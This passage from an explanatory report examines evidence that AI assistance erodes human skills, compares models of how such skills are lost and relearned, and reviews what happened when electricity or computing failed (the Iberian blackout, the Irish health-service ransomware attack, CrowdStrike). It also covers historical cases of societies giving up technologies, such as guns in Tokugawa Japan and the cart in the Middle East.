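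### Newcomers who never learn

The evidence is stronger for people who are still learning. *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* (Bastani et al., 2024) reports an experiment with nearly a thousand high-school mathematics students. Some practised with OpenAI's language model GPT-4 in an ordinary chat window, others used a version with safeguards designed to give hints instead of answers, and a control group had no AI. On a later exam without help, students who had used ordinary GPT-4 scored 17 percent lower than the control group. The safeguards largely removed this harm. According to *Generative AI Can Harm Learning*, a summary of the study, the students had used GPT-4 as a "crutch" during practice.

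These students learned less of the new material they were practising, rather than forgetting what they already knew. *Epistemic Transfer in AI-Assisted Verification* (2026) describes a similar result from a randomised trial by Shen and Tamkin, in which programmers with access to AI ended up knowing less about an unfamiliar software library. It also describes a 2024 study by Karny and colleagues, in which AI helped people while they had it but had no detectable effect on their skill afterwards.

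*AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (Liu, Christian and colleagues, 2026) tested people on fractions, which most adults have already learned. In the first experiment, participants worked on 12 problems with or without GPT-5 and then three more without help. Those who had used AI solved 57 percent of the last three, against 74 percent for the control group. But the researchers had dropped anyone who solved fewer than three of the first 12, and weak participants with AI could meet this threshold by copying its answers. The rule removed 43 of 163 people from the control group and only 6 of 191 from the AI group, which made the control group look better.

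In a second experiment with 585 people, the researchers screened everyone before the AI was available. The gap shrank to 71 percent against 77 percent but was still larger than chance would easily explain. People who said they had mainly asked the AI for answers solved 65 percent, and those who said they had asked for hints solved 76 percent. Participants chose how to use the AI, so this difference may partly reflect existing differences between the two groups.

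The AI users had practiced less, and some may have become less willing to make an effort, but a 15-minute session is too short for anyone to forget fractions. *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026) supports this explanation with an experiment on logic puzzles. People used AI more when requests cost less, and those who used it did worse once it was removed. Their later performance depended more on how much reasoning they had done themselves than on how often they had asked for help.

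AI can also help newcomers learn. Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues (2025) report in *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training* that doctors who trained with AI later performed better colonoscopies than those who trained conventionally. The study compared only six doctors, but the result is plausible because the AI shows trainees where to look and leaves the rest of the examination to them.

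### How a whole group can get stuck

Forgetting could also make it harder for a whole profession to give up AI. Lambiotte (2026), in *Skill erosion, individual memory and the reversibility of AI adoption*, models workers who do a task either alone or with AI. A worker alone earns an amount equal to their skill, s, which runs from 0 to 1. A worker with AI earns a benefit, b, which is the same for everyone. Skill grows with practice and erodes with AI use:

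working alone: ds/dt = λ(1 − s)

working with AI: ds/dt = −λs

λ is the rate at which workers gain skill by practising and lose it by relying on AI. In Lambiotte's base case, λ is 0.2 per week if workers reconsider their method about once a week. At that rate, a beginner who practises reaches 63 percent of full skill in five weeks, and an expert who relies on AI loses 63 percent of their skill in the same time. These times are illustrative, because he has not fitted the model to data.

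When workers reconsider, they look at a random colleague. If the colleague uses the other method, they copy it with this probability:

½ + 0.4 × (colleague's earnings − own earnings)

AI users who copy a successful expert know what the expert earns but do not consider what they would earn themselves, so they end up working alone with poor skills.

Experts working without AI earn 1 each, so AI spreads among them only if the payoff from using it, b, is above 1. Once everyone relies on AI and has lost their skill, someone who stops using it earns almost nothing at first. Their skill grows while they work alone, but each time they reconsider, they have roughly an even chance of going back to AI, so they last about two weeks on average. Working alone spreads only if each person who tries it wins over more than one AI user before going back. Lambiotte proves that this happens when the average skill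 of people working alone exceeds b, which in his base case requires b to be below 0.32.

Suppose b starts at 0.6, rises to 1.1 because AI gets better or cheaper, and later falls back.

| Stage | Benefit of AI (b) | Earnings without AI | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the rise | 0.6 | 1 | Experts work alone |
| During the rise | 1.1 | 1 at first | AI spreads and skills erode |
| After the fall | 0.6 | About 0.26 on average for a holdout | Everyone still relies on AI |
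| After a further fall | 0.3 | About 0.32 on average for a holdout | People return to working alone |

AI is worth 0.6 both before its value rises and after it falls back. At first nobody wants it, because experts earn more without it. After the fall, people keep using it, although they would earn more if they all had their old skills back.

The rise has to last long enough for skills to erode. Lambiotte simulated a rise from 0.6 to 1.2 in a version where a few workers always try a method at random. After a 15-week rise, the group always went back to working alone, but after 17 weeks it always stayed with AI. A rise to only 1.1 would probably have to last longer, because AI would spread more slowly.

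The speed of forgetting affects how long the rise must last but not the 0.32 threshold, which depends on how fast people relearn. If they relearn twice as fast, the threshold rises to 0.49, so a smaller fall in b is enough to bring them back. Retraining could therefore make a return possible in cases where slower forgetting would not.

The outcome also depends on who still has the skill. Lambiotte simulated groups in which 70 percent of workers used AI and average skill was 0.6. Some groups gave up AI and others came to rely on it completely, depending on whether the skilled people were working without it. In that example, the skill of someone working without AI affected the outcome about three times as much as the skill of an AI user.

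The trap exists in large part because the workers lack foresight. By Lambiotte's equations, a worker with no skill who gives up AI when b is 0.6 would earn more than an AI user after about five weeks, and would have recovered the early losses after about 11 weeks. A patient worker, or an employer willing to pay for retraining, could therefore escape. Real skills may take years to relearn, which would make waiting much more expensive.

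Lambiotte also assumes that AI is equally useful to experts and beginners. When he assumes instead that experts benefit more, a group can get stuck over a much narrower range of b.

### When relearning needs skill

Park, Kim and Han (2026), in *The enrichment paradox*, reach a much gloomier conclusion. In their model, H is people's capability, from 0 to 1, and D is the share of tasks they delegate to AI:

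dH/dt = α(H + ε)(1 − H)(1 − D) − βHD

In this model, people learn by doing tasks themselves and forget in proportion to how much they delegate. The main difference from Lambiotte's model is the factor (H + ε), which makes learning depend on what people already know. The small constant ε, normally 0.01, lets people with no skill relearn, but only very slowly. In Lambiotte's model, people learn fastest when they have no skill.

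Park and colleagues conclude that a society that delegated to AI for a decade would need centuries of practice to recover. To show how much this result depends on the assumption about learning, the table gives the time needed to go from no skill to half of full skill after all AI is gone, with the same learning rate of 0.05 throughout.

| Learning assumption | Time units to reach half of full skill |
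|---|---|
| Learning does not require existing skill, as in Lambiotte's model | 14 |
| Park and colleagues' equation, ε = 0.25 | 29 |
| Park and colleagues' equation, ε = 0.01 | 92 |
| Park and colleagues' equation, ε = 0 | Never |

Skill loss is nearly irreversible in the paper because it assumes that relearning requires existing skill, and even the paper's own equation does not support a recovery time of centuries. The paper gives a recovery time of about 2,000 units in one place and about 78 in another, but the equation gives 92. At the paper's standard forgetting rate, people who delegate everything lose half of their skill in about 23 units, so recovering the first half from nothing takes about four times as long. Recovery is slow but possible, provided that people cannot go back to AI in the meantime.

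Park and colleagues also estimate that capability collapses once AI reaches about 85 percent of expert performance, a level they think GPT-4 reached in 2023. They concede that this threshold is a hypothesis based on the form of their equations and that nobody has observed it.

Their calibration adds little support. They set the forgetting rate in each of four fields from a single measured decline. For endoscopists, they converted the 21 percent relative fall in the Polish detection rate into a forgetting rate of 0.02 a week. One adjustable number will always fit one observation, as they acknowledge, so the match does not test the model. The observations are also doubtful measures of forgetting. Bastani's students had never learned the material. For pilots, Park and colleagues treated a 38 percent failure rate on a test as a 38 percent loss of skill. None of the four measurements covers relearning,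 which determines whether the loss is reversible.

The model was also fitted to mathematics scores in PISA, an international test of 15-year-olds. With three adjustable numbers and each country's rate of internet use, it accounts for 94.6 percent of the variation among 102 scores from 15 countries. Much of that variation is probably the difference between countries that always score high and those that always score low, which is not evidence of skill loss. Internet use is also a poor measure of how much mathematics students delegate.

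The average PISA mathematics score in the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, fell from 500 in 2003 to 472 in 2022. Of that 28-point drop, 17 points came after 2018, a period that includes the Covid-19 school closures. Each round tests a new group of teenagers, so the scores are not evidence that anyone forgot what they once knew.

### Evidence that could decide between the models

An experiment could compare the two models by taking AI away from people who have lost different amounts of skill and measuring how fast they relearn. In Lambiotte's model, someone with 10 percent of full skill improves almost twice as fast as someone with 50 percent. In Park and colleagues' model, the person with 10 percent improves less than half as fast as the person with 50 percent. Researchers would need to randomly assign people to different periods of AI use, so that those who lost the most skill were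 not just the weakest to begin with. They would also need to test people several times after removing the AI, since a single test measures only how much skill is left.

None of the studies described here measured relearning. Pedersen and colleagues tested doctors after removing AI but found no loss of skill, so there was no relearning to measure.

The answer may differ between the three kinds of loss. People usually relearn a skill faster than they first learned it, which supports Lambiotte's assumption for individuals who have forgotten. Park and colleagues' assumption is more plausible for a society where only a few practitioners remain to teach, because they can train only a few learners at a time. Park and colleagues make a similar distinction, linking an ε of 0.25 to what individuals retain and 0.01 to the loss of whole institutions.

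### One day in five without AI

The obvious remedy for forgetting is to make people practise. Park and colleagues propose that workers go without AI for 20 percent of their tasks or one day a week, and claim that this preserves "92% more capability". They simulated several levels of mandatory practice, assuming that AI performs at 90 percent of expert level.

| Tasks done without AI | Capability (full skill = 1) |
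|---|---|
| No requirement | 0.159 |
| 10% | 0.218 |
| 20% | 0.305 |
| 30% | 0.418 |
| 40% | 0.528 |

The 92 percent is the increase in retained skill, from 0.159 to 0.305 of full skill. Workers would still have lost more than two-thirds of their skill, although Park and colleagues say elsewhere that the policy would preserve most of it. Keeping even half of it would take nearly two days a week.

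The right amount of practice depends on how fast people learn and forget. Lambiotte's equations assume the two speeds are equal, so someone who works alone 20 percent of the time ends up with 20 percent of full skill. If they forgot only a tenth as fast as they learned, the same practice would keep about 71 percent. A single rule for all jobs would therefore require too much practice of some skills and too little of others.

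The type of practice also matters. Park and colleagues cite advice from America's aviation regulator that pilots should fly by hand more often. Pilots might gain more from navigating without a map display, because Casner and colleagues found that hand-flying was the skill they kept best.

Practicing without AI can harm patients when the AI improves detection. Zhou cites a review of 44 trials in which doctors found adenomas in 44.7 percent of patients with AI and 36.7 percent without it. If those figures held everywhere, a hospital that switched AI off one day in five would miss adenomas in about 16 more patients per thousand. Practicing on simulators or recorded examinations would avoid these misses, though doctors might concentrate less when no patient is at risk. At Zhou's hospital, AI made no significant difference to detection, so working without it would do patients little harm.

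A weekly day without AI may come too late for newcomers who have never learned the task. Schools can teach the unaided method first, or use AI that gives hints, as Bastani and colleagues did. Software can also prompt people to think about how they are using it. *Designing Against Deskilling* (2026) found that such feedback led people to hand less over to AI assistants.

Keeping teachers requires someone to pay them even when few people need the skill. A country could support a small group who always work without AI. Lambiotte's results suggest that this group's skill would count for more than the same amount of skill spread among AI users. The group could train others over months or years, as the Merchant Marine Academy could for celestial navigation. It would help much less in a sudden failure, when every hospital ward needs staff who can already follow its paper procedures.

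## What happens when electricity or computing is withdrawn

The best evidence on what happens when electricity or computing is withdrawn comes from accidents and attacks, because no country has shut either off as an experiment. These events test a society's fallbacks, such as batteries, generators and paper forms, which keep a function going while the usual technology is unavailable.

### The Iberian blackout

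At 12:33 on 28 April 2025, mainland Spain and Portugal lost their electricity. *The 2025 Iberian Blackout* (Bialek, 2026) puts the number of people affected at 55 million and traces the failure to high voltage in the Spanish grid. In the half hour before, the grid operator had been damping swings in the flow of power, partly by reconnecting idle lines and reducing exports to France. The swings stopped, but the lines now carried less power, which raises voltage. Some power plants, mostly wind and solar, disconnected automatically. They had been helping to hold the voltage down, so each disconnection pushed it higher and triggered further disconnections. The system collapsed less than 90 seconds after the first plants disconnected.

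According to *The 2025 Iberian Peninsula blackout* (Morão, 2026), Portugal's power plants had no voltage problems and stayed connected until Spain's loss of generation lowered the frequency of the grid the two countries share. Emergency systems in both countries disconnected customers to match the falling supply, but this raised the voltage further.

Services then failed roughly in the order their stored energy ran out. All trains run by Renfe, Spain's state railway, stopped at once, and hospitals switched to generators, according to AlphaGalileo's *When the lights went out*. The backup at Lisbon's airport protected safety much better than it protected service. Air traffic control kept working throughout, but airlines cancelled 348 flights carrying 66,000 passengers (figures from Review Energy's *Portugal's critical sectors adopt renewable solutions in post-blackout recovery*).

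Home internet also went down immediately, because routers need mains power, and people turned to their mobile phones. Kehoe (2025), in *From Vulnerability to Resilience*, used signal data from a large sample of phones to track mobile service in Portugal. The smallest mobile sites had no batteries and stopped working immediately. Others had batteries that last between two and eight hours, according to INESC TEC's *The blackout that left millions unreachable across the Iberian Peninsula*. Phone companies switched off their 5G equipment, which uses a lot of power, to make the batteries last longer. After two hours, just over 10 percent of users had no service, and by the evening more than a third did not.

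At the worst point, about 16 percent of MEO's customers had no service, compared with nearly 30 percent of NOS's, almost 70 percent of Vodafone's and more than 90 percent of DIGI's. DIGI was a new operator with little backup power, and most of its customers had no signal for over a day. All four companies lost power from the same grid, so much of the difference came from how much backup each had installed.

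### Why telecoms, payments and water fail together

A card payment needs power at the till, a phone or internet connection, and the bank's computers. A shop can usually work around a single fault, for example by using a mobile connection if its internet fails or sending customers to a cash machine if its card terminal breaks. A blackout disables these alternatives as well. In Spain's April 2025 blackout, card transactions fell by about 55 percent compared with a similar Monday three weeks earlier, according to Banco de España, Spain's central bank.

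Suppose a shopper has three ways to pay and each fails independently on one day in a thousand. All three would fail on the same day about once in 2.7 million years. If all three instead fail only when the power does, they fail together about once every three years. Someone who checked each method separately would find the same reliability in both cases.

Fallbacks can also interfere with one another. Mobile networks had to carry the traffic from home internet while operators were trying to save battery power. Generators need diesel, and delivering it takes drivers, phones and filling stations whose pumps run on electricity. The Portuguese news agency Lusa (2026) reported recommendations to set minimum backup times for communications at critical sites and to have tested plans for refuelling generators.

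Water systems depend on electric pumps and often on remote control over a phone network. Tanks on high ground can supply a town by gravity for some hours, but tall buildings that rely on their own pumps may lose water much sooner. There is little evidence of how water supplies were affected on 28 April. EIS Council, a group that campaigns for protection against long blackouts, says that pumping stations and treatment works stopped and left neighbourhoods without clean water, but it has an interest in stressing such failures.

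The emergency number, 112, was a useful exception. Portugal's telecoms regulator found that callers on fixed lines had great difficulty reaching it, but that it worked wherever at least one mobile network did (Lusa (2025)). A mobile phone could call 112 through any of the four companies' working masts, so a call could still go through after one company's batteries ran out if another's lasted longer.

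### Restarting the grid

Most power stations need electricity to start, because their pumps and controls run on it. To restore a grid, engineers therefore begin with hydroelectric plants that can start without outside power, or with power from a neighbouring country. The Spanish government's report on the blackout describes how engineers built several "islands" of supply, added power stations and customers to each in small steps, and then joined the islands together.

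| Time | Progress in Spain |
|---|---|
| 12:44 | Power arrives from France |
| 13:04 | Power arrives from Morocco |
| 13:07 | First customers reconnected, near the French border |
| 14:34 | Moroccan supply drops out and the southern island has to restart |
| 15:14 | First thermal power station connects |
| 17:49 to 19:53 | The main islands join up |
| 22:30 | About half of demand restored (23:32 elsewhere in the same report) |
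| 07:00 next day | 99.95 percent of demand restored |

Several power plants that were supposed to start without outside power could not do so reliably and had to wait for it. Distribution companies could not operate some substations remotely, so crews had to drive to them. Restoring electricity then depended partly on the crews reaching the control centres, which was difficult because communications were failing for lack of electricity. Spain had two neighbours with working grids. If the collapse had spread to France, the isolated sections of the grid being restarted in northern Spain would have lost the supply that supported them.

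### Deaths and costs

Officials counted eight deaths, seven in Spain and one in Portugal. Four resulted from substitutes for mains power, such as generators that give off carbon monoxide and candles that start fires.

Other deaths may not have been attributed to the blackout. Konstantinoudis and Riou (2026), in *Excess mortality attributable to the 2025 Iberian Peninsula blackout*, used records from 2010 to 2024 to predict how many people would have died without it. They estimate 167 extra deaths in Spain over three days, with a plausible range of 28 to 300, and no clear increase in Portugal. Over the full week, the Spanish estimate drops to 72, with a range from 202 fewer deaths to 319 more. It may drop because some very frail people died only a few days earlier than they otherwise would have, but adding days also makes the estimate noisier.

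Spain's official monitoring system estimated a similar 147 excess deaths over three days, but the range around that estimate included zero. *Exploring all-cause mortality surveillance during the Iberian Peninsula power outage, Spain* (García-García, León-Gómez and colleagues, 2025) reports that 11 of the other 161 days examined had a larger three-day excess, so the increase could be due to chance. Konstantinoudis and Riou find the clearest increase among people over 84, whereas García-García and colleagues find it among those aged 65 to 84. The blackout probably killed more than eight people, but the true number is very uncertain. The weather that week was mild, and a blackout in a heatwave could be much deadlier.

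Estimates of the blackout's economic cost to Spain vary more than tenfold. The lowest, €400 million, comes from CaixaBank's analysis of card payments, online purchases and cash withdrawals (The Brussels Times, *Blackout cost Spain €400 million*, 2025). Spain's main business lobby, the CEOE, put the loss at €1.6 billion (Deccan Herald, *Post-blackout in Spain and Portugal, companies count the cost*, 2025). The highest estimate is from the investment bank RBC, as cited by EPRINC (2026), an American energy research group. For comparison, Spain produces about €4.1 billion of output on an average day.

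| Estimate | Cost | Share of one day's output |
|---|---|---|
| CaixaBank | Nearly €400 million | About 10% |
| CEOE | €1.6 billion | About 39% |
| RBC | €2.25 billion to €4.5 billion | 54% to 109% |

CaixaBank's figure is low partly because households made some of their missed purchases later that week. It also captures little of the losses at factories. The CEOE warned that refineries could need a week or more to restart and that some industrial ovens were damaged. A year later, the oil company Repsol was planning to claim about €125 million for its refineries alone, according to Euro Weekly News' *Spain's 2025 blackout one year on* (2026). As the theory of scarce inputs predicts, even the lowest estimate is well above the few percent of output that an economy typically spends on electricity.

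### Ireland's health service on paper

On 14 May 2021, criminals attacked the Health Service Executive (HSE), which runs Ireland's public health system. They used ransomware, software that scrambles files until the victim pays, and the HSE shut down all its computer systems nationwide. Hospitals still had electricity, medicines and trained staff, but they lost access to patient records, laboratory systems and payroll, as HIPAA Journal's *Learnings from a Major Healthcare Ransomware Attack* describes.

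Doctors and nurses went back to pen and paper. Paper forms can do much of a hospital computer's work of storing records and carrying messages, but more slowly, because someone has to walk to the laboratory and back. Staff cannot deliver radiotherapy from a paper form, though, because the machine follows a treatment plan held on a computer. The paper fallback worked partly because hospitals did less. The Stack, a technology news site, reports that 31 of 54 acute hospitals cancelled services ranging from surgery to radiotherapy. Emergency departments stayed open. The Rotunda, a maternity hospital in Dublin, at first cancelled most outpatient visits except for women at least 36 weeks pregnant.

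The attackers soon handed over a usable decryption key, according to BLG's *Healthcare cyber attacks* (2022). Restoring service still took 130 days, based on figures in the Comptroller and Auditor General's *Financial impact of cyber security attack* (2022). Systems came back gradually, so most hospitals did not rely entirely on paper throughout. The HSE had no documented plan for recovering its systems from an attack on this scale, which probably delayed recovery.

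The Irish Sun (2021) put the expected cost of the HSE cyberattack at €100 million, including 30,000 replacement devices. That is about 0.5% of the HSE's yearly budget, but it excludes the harm to patients whose treatment was delayed, which is a large part of what dependence on computers means in a hospital. Ireland may also have coped better than a more computerised country would, because many of its hospitals still kept paper charts in 2021 and their staff knew how to use them.

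### The CrowdStrike update

A mistake can cut off computing as abruptly as an attack can. On 19 July 2024, the American security company CrowdStrike sent out a faulty update that crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers. These were less than 1 percent of the world's Windows machines, but many belonged to airlines, banks and hospitals. Delta Air Lines cancelled about 7,000 flights over five days, and many British family doctors lost access to their electronic records and used paper instead.

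CrowdStrike withdrew the update after 78 minutes. Many crashed computers could not stay on long enough to download the correction, so technicians had to repair them one at a time, much as Spanish crews had to drive to their substations. About 97 percent of the affected machines were running again within a week. Recovery was far quicker than in Ireland because the files were intact and technicians knew what was wrong.

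### The return to paper ballots

Voting is one of the few functions from which governments have deliberately removed computers, or at least stopped relying on them alone. After the disputed 2000 presidential election, American counties replaced punch cards and lever machines, often with electronic machines that stored votes in memory. The share of registered voters living in places that used such machines rose from about 12 percent in 2000 to about 38 percent in 2006. Some had printers, but many left no paper record.

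The weakness of paperless voting became obvious in 2006, when about 18,000 electronic ballots in Sarasota County, Florida, contained no vote in a congressional race decided by 369 votes. Voters might have skipped the race or missed it on a badly designed screen, or the machine might have lost their choices. Without paper, officials could not recount what voters had marked. The next year, Florida passed a law returning most voters to paper ballots. Evidence of Russian interference in the 2016 election persuaded other states to follow. Federal officials estimated that 82 percent of votes had a paper record in 2016 and about 95 percent in 2020. By 2024 the share was about 98 percent.

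By 2006, almost all Dutch municipalities used voting computers. That year, campaigners showed on television that they could tamper with the most common model. Radio signals from some machines could also reveal how a person was voting. The government withdrew approval for the machines in 2007, and voters went back to marking paper ballots with a red pencil.

Germany's Constitutional Court reached a similar result on legal grounds. In March 2009 it ruled that the voting machines used in the 2005 federal election were unconstitutional, because citizens must be able to check the essential steps of an election without specialist knowledge. The court found no evidence that the machines had miscounted, so it let the election result stand. The ruling allowed electronic voting that ordinary people could verify, but Germany has continued to use paper ballots in federal elections.

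These changes were fairly easy because voting is a single function, performed on a few days a year, and paper ballots had never disappeared. Many American counties already used them for postal votes, and voters need almost no training to fill one in. Virginia banned its remaining paperless machines in September 2017, two months before a state election, and the places that had used them switched in time. The cost was also modest. Congress provided $380 million in 2018 and another $425 million before the 2020 election for election security in general, or about $5 per registered voter.

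Governments also had a clear reason to switch, since a recount needs evidence that does not depend on the machine being checked. Brazil, however, still votes on machines that print no paper record of each vote, and in 2021 its Congress rejected a proposal to add one.

American elections still rely on computers after the return to paper ballots. Scanners count most of the ballots, some voters mark theirs on a touchscreen that prints them, and databases hold the lists of voters. Officials can check the scanners by counting a sample of the paper ballots by hand, which lets them catch a computer's mistakes while keeping its speed.

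### Keeping cash usable in Sweden

Sweden has tried to preserve cash before losing it. In 2010 about four in ten Swedes had used cash for their most recent purchase in a shop, but by 2023 only about one in ten had. Banks had closed cash services and many shops refused notes. As fewer people use cash, its fixed costs are spread over fewer users, as happens with filling stations when few petrol cars remain. Businesses therefore have a reason to drop cash even if the country would need it in a crisis.

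Since 2020, Swedish law has required the largest banks to provide cash services within a reasonable distance of nearly everyone. In 2024 the government advised households to keep at least a week's supply of cash in different denominations, and an official inquiry proposed requiring some businesses and public bodies to accept cash. The central bank has also worked with banks and shops to let people buy food, medicine and fuel by card when the network is down. These measures preserve a fallback while most Swedes still pay electronically.

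The blackout in Spain supports the advice to hold notes at home, because cash machines don't work without power. Faella and Zamora-Pérez (2025), in *Keep calm and carry cash*, a study for the European Central Bank, stress that cash works offline. The Connexion's *European Central Bank recommends keeping €70* reports their advice to keep enough for about 72 hours, and says that authorities in countries such as the Netherlands, Austria and Finland suggest €70 to €100 a person. That would cover food and a journey home, but not a month's rent. A shop whose tills and stock system have failed may also be unable to sell anything, even for cash.

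### Sudden failures and planned exits

Governments have removed computers from particular functions, and other functions have run on paper for days or months, but no modern state has chosen to give up computing generally. When the Dutch government gave up voting computers, it still used computers to collect taxes and pay pensions. It could judge paper ballots on their merits because the systems outside the polling station did not change.

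Some losses are larger in an outage than they would be in a general exit, because nobody has time to prepare for an outage. With a year's notice, a refinery could shut down without damaging its equipment, a railway could bring its trains into stations, and a hospital could print its records and train its staff.

The losses from a short outage also understate the harm of a long one, because people use what they have stored and postpone what can wait. If CaixaBank's figure for one day applied to every day of the year, Spain would lose about €146 billion, or roughly a tenth of its annual output, which is far too little for a modern country without electricity. Shoppers who missed a purchase on Monday made it on Wednesday, hospital generators had fuel in their tanks, and shops had food that refrigerated lorries had delivered the week before. After a month without power, that fuel and food would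 be gone, and the refineries that make diesel for the generators would have been idle too.

Ireland's 130-day disruption is closer to a long withdrawal of computing, but only one organisation, the Health Service Executive (HSE), lost its systems. The HSE could buy new computers and call in outside experts, and the companies that made its drugs, delivered its supplies and handled its bank payments still had working computers. In a general withdrawal, those companies would have lost their computers too.

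## Societies that gave up a widely used technology

People who believe a society could give up a general-purpose technology usually cite a few historical cases. The best known is Japan, which is supposed to have given up guns for two centuries. Others are Japanese farmers' switch from ploughs to hoes, the disappearance of carts from the Middle East, and Cuba's return to oxen and bicycles when its Soviet oil ran out.

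A useful precedent must meet four conditions. People used the technology widely, in many different activities. Its use fell and stayed low for decades. The people who gave it up could have continued but chose not to. The fall is not explained by a better substitute. The CFC ban fails the fourth condition because substitutes explain the fall in use, and the return to paper ballots fails the first because voting is a single function.

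### Firearms in Tokugawa Japan

Portuguese traders brought matchlock guns to the Japanese island of Tanegashima in 1543, during a long civil war. According to MLIT's *Guns in Early Modern Japan*, a Japanese government text, the local lord bought two and ordered a swordsmith to copy them. By 1575, one warlord could put 10,000 gunners into a single battle. The war ended in the early seventeenth century under the Tokugawa family, whose military government, the shogunate, ruled until the 1860s.

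Noel Perrin, an English professor at Dartmouth College, argued in a 1979 book that Japan "voluntarily chose to give up an advanced military weapon" and returned to the sword. *Putting the genie back in the barrel (part 1)*, a history blog that quotes him, says Perrin wished the story offered a blueprint for nuclear disarmament.

The shogunate controlled guns mainly by controlling the people who made them. *Putting the genie back in the barrel (part 4)* summarises Perrin's account that in 1607 the government ordered makers of guns and gunpowder to move to one town and get permission before filling any order. A Commissioner of Guns approved almost no orders except the shogun's own, and the shogun paid gunsmiths even when he had no work for them. For most of the eighteenth century, the shogunate alternated between ordering 35 large guns one year and 250 small ones the next, an average of about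 140 a year. At that rate, arming 10,000 gunners would have taken 70 years.

Like the regulators of leaded petrol, the shogunate benefited from having few producers to watch, but some gunmakers escaped its oversight. According to MLIT's *Gun Manufacturing Around Japan*, the lord of Sendai, in the north, secretly sent craftsmen to learn the trade and set up a hidden gun works that ran until the nineteenth century.

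Limiting production also did little about the guns people already had. Matchlocks could last for centuries. In the 1904 war with Russia, Japanese soldiers reportedly carried refitted guns from the 1600s. Samurai Archives, a history wiki, gives estimates of 150,000 to 200,000 guns in circulation under the Tokugawa.

Many of Japan's guns were in villages. *Giving Up the Gun* (Enomoto 2018), a reply to Perrin's book of the same name, draws on Japanese historians who have counted villagers' guns in local records.

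| Place | Year | Villagers' guns |
|---|---|---|
| Main parts of Kumamoto domain | 1634 | 1,630 |
| Main parts of Kumamoto domain | 1641 | 2,173 |
| Matsumoto domain | 1687 | More than 1,000 |
| Shiiba mountain villages | 1745 | 436 |
| Shiiba mountain villages | 1836 | 586 |

In Matsumoto, the samurai had 200 guns, a fifth as many as the villagers. Shiiba, which had 955 households in 1745, had nearly one gun for every two households. These local records cannot establish a national trend, but they are enough to refute Perrin's claim that Japan became almost entirely gun-free.

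Villagers in Tokugawa Japan used guns as farm tools, to shoot or frighten off the boar, deer and monkeys that ate their crops. The villages policed the guns themselves. One village refused to renew a man's permission because his neighbours thought him selfish, and gave the gun to someone the villagers trusted. The authorities often chose to regulate guns rather than confiscate them. After a major uprising in 1637 and 1638, one lord took 324 guns from the surviving rebels, but his successor returned them in 1639. Lords and villagers also informally understood that neither side would shoot at the other, and protesters who brought guns fired them as signals.

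The use of guns in war did fall in Japan, and historians disagree about why. Peter Lorge and Conrad Totman, both quoted in the blog, think guns lost their importance because the fighting stopped. Alexander Astroth gives more credit to the shogunate, which he says deliberately ended gunmaking and innovation. Both explanations could be right, since lords who could not buy guns would have found it harder to start another war. But if peace removed most of the need for military guns, Japan is poor evidence that a country can give up a technology it still needs.

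Isolation also helped the shogunate control guns. For more than two centuries it tightly restricted foreign contact, and no foreign army with better guns tested its policy. When Western warships arrived in the mid-nineteenth century, the government urged the lords to make the weapons it had kept from them for generations.

Enomoto instead traces Japan's strict modern gun control to 1945, when the American-led occupation ordered the government to disarm civilians. By the end of March 1946, the authorities had collected about 396,000 rifles, 384,000 hunting guns and 900,000 swords. Japan kept the ban after regaining independence in 1952, with exceptions for licensed hunters. The ban is a better example of a lasting reversal than the one Perrin described, although a foreign army imposed it and guns, unlike general-purpose technologies, have only a few uses.

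### Plough animals and wheels in Japan

Plough animals were more important to Japan's economy than guns, and farmers gave many of them up during the same period. Macfarlane and Harrison (2000), in *Technological Evolution and Involution*, rely largely on the reports of foreign travellers. An early seventeenth-century account says the Japanese ploughed with oxen and horses, as the English did. In the 1690s, the German physician Engelbert Kaempfer still saw farmers raising many calves for the plough. The Swedish botanist Carl Peter Thunberg, who came in the 1770s, saw farmers breaking up their rice fields with hoes and guessed that all Japan had fewer horses than a single Swedish town.

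The historian Akira Hayami found that the number of draught animals in Japan fell after the seventeenth century, as people took over their work with hoes and spades. Historians call this an "industrious revolution", in contrast to Europe's industrial one.

The change was never complete. Thunberg saw oxen ploughing the wettest fields, and a century later the American zoologist Edward Morse saw bulls and cows pulling several kinds of plough. Travellers who kept to the main roads may also have missed a good deal. Macfarlane and Harrison describe their account as rough and preliminary.

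The evidence that the Japanese gave up the wheel is weak. They never adopted the wheelbarrow, which was common in China, and instead carried earth in baskets or slung it from poles. An attempt to introduce the water wheel from China in the ninth century failed, although some districts later used water power to lift water or pound rice. Carts were already rare in the 1690s, when Kaempfer noticed a rough one carrying stone. Thunberg saw them only around Kyoto, where they had to keep to one side of the road because they broke up the surface. Their rarity would be a reversal only if carts had once been common.

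Macfarlane and Harrison attribute the loss of animals mainly to scarce land and cheap labour. Draught animals turn only about 3 to 5 percent of the energy in their fodder into work, and in a crowded country the land that grows the fodder could feed people instead. In a hypothetical example, an ox saves a family 60 days of digging a year but eats fodder from land that could have grown 100 kilograms of rice. If a day's labour is worth 2 kilograms of rice, the ox saves labour worth 120 kilograms and is worth keeping. If population growth lowers the wage to 1.5 kilograms, the ox saves only 90 kilograms' worth, and the family does better with a hoe.

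Religion may have contributed, since many Japanese Buddhists would not eat meat or drink milk, which made livestock less valuable. But Buddhists elsewhere in Asia kept and ate animals. The religious objection was also much older than the decline in livestock, so it cannot easily explain the timing.

The Japanese had no lasting objection to wheels. The rickshaw appeared in Tokyo around 1869, and within a few years the city had as many as 50,000. Men pulled them, which fits the explanation that labour was cheap.

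Individual households in Japan chose the hoe over plough animals because it was the better tool at the prices they faced. Nobody made that decision for the country as a whole. The case is still useful because it contradicts the idea that technology only moves from muscle towards machines. A change in relative prices can make an older method worth using again, even when everyone knows about the newer one.

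### The camel and the cart

Carts, wagons and chariots were common in the ancient Middle East but had almost disappeared by about 600. Columbia News' *Professor’s Freewheeling Investigation of Wheels* dates the change to between 200 and 500, and the reference article *Land Transportation* dates it to between about 300 and 600. Wheeled vehicles did not return to most of the region until after 1800. People stopped using wheels for transport, but potters kept their wheels and farmers kept their waterwheels.

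Wheeled transport may also have been less important in earlier times than people assume. The historian George Basalla, quoted in No Tech Magazine, thought so because pack animals had always carried much of the load.

Bulliet (1973) argues in *Why They Lost The Wheel* that the camel replaced the cart because it was cheaper. A camel carried 300 to 500 pounds, ate desert plants that had no other use, and needed little wood for its equipment in a region where wood was scarce. Prices set by the Roman emperor Diocletian imply that camel transport cost about 20 percent less than wagon transport. As with Fogel's Chicago wheat merchants, a modest difference in cost was enough to shift almost all traffic to the cheaper option.

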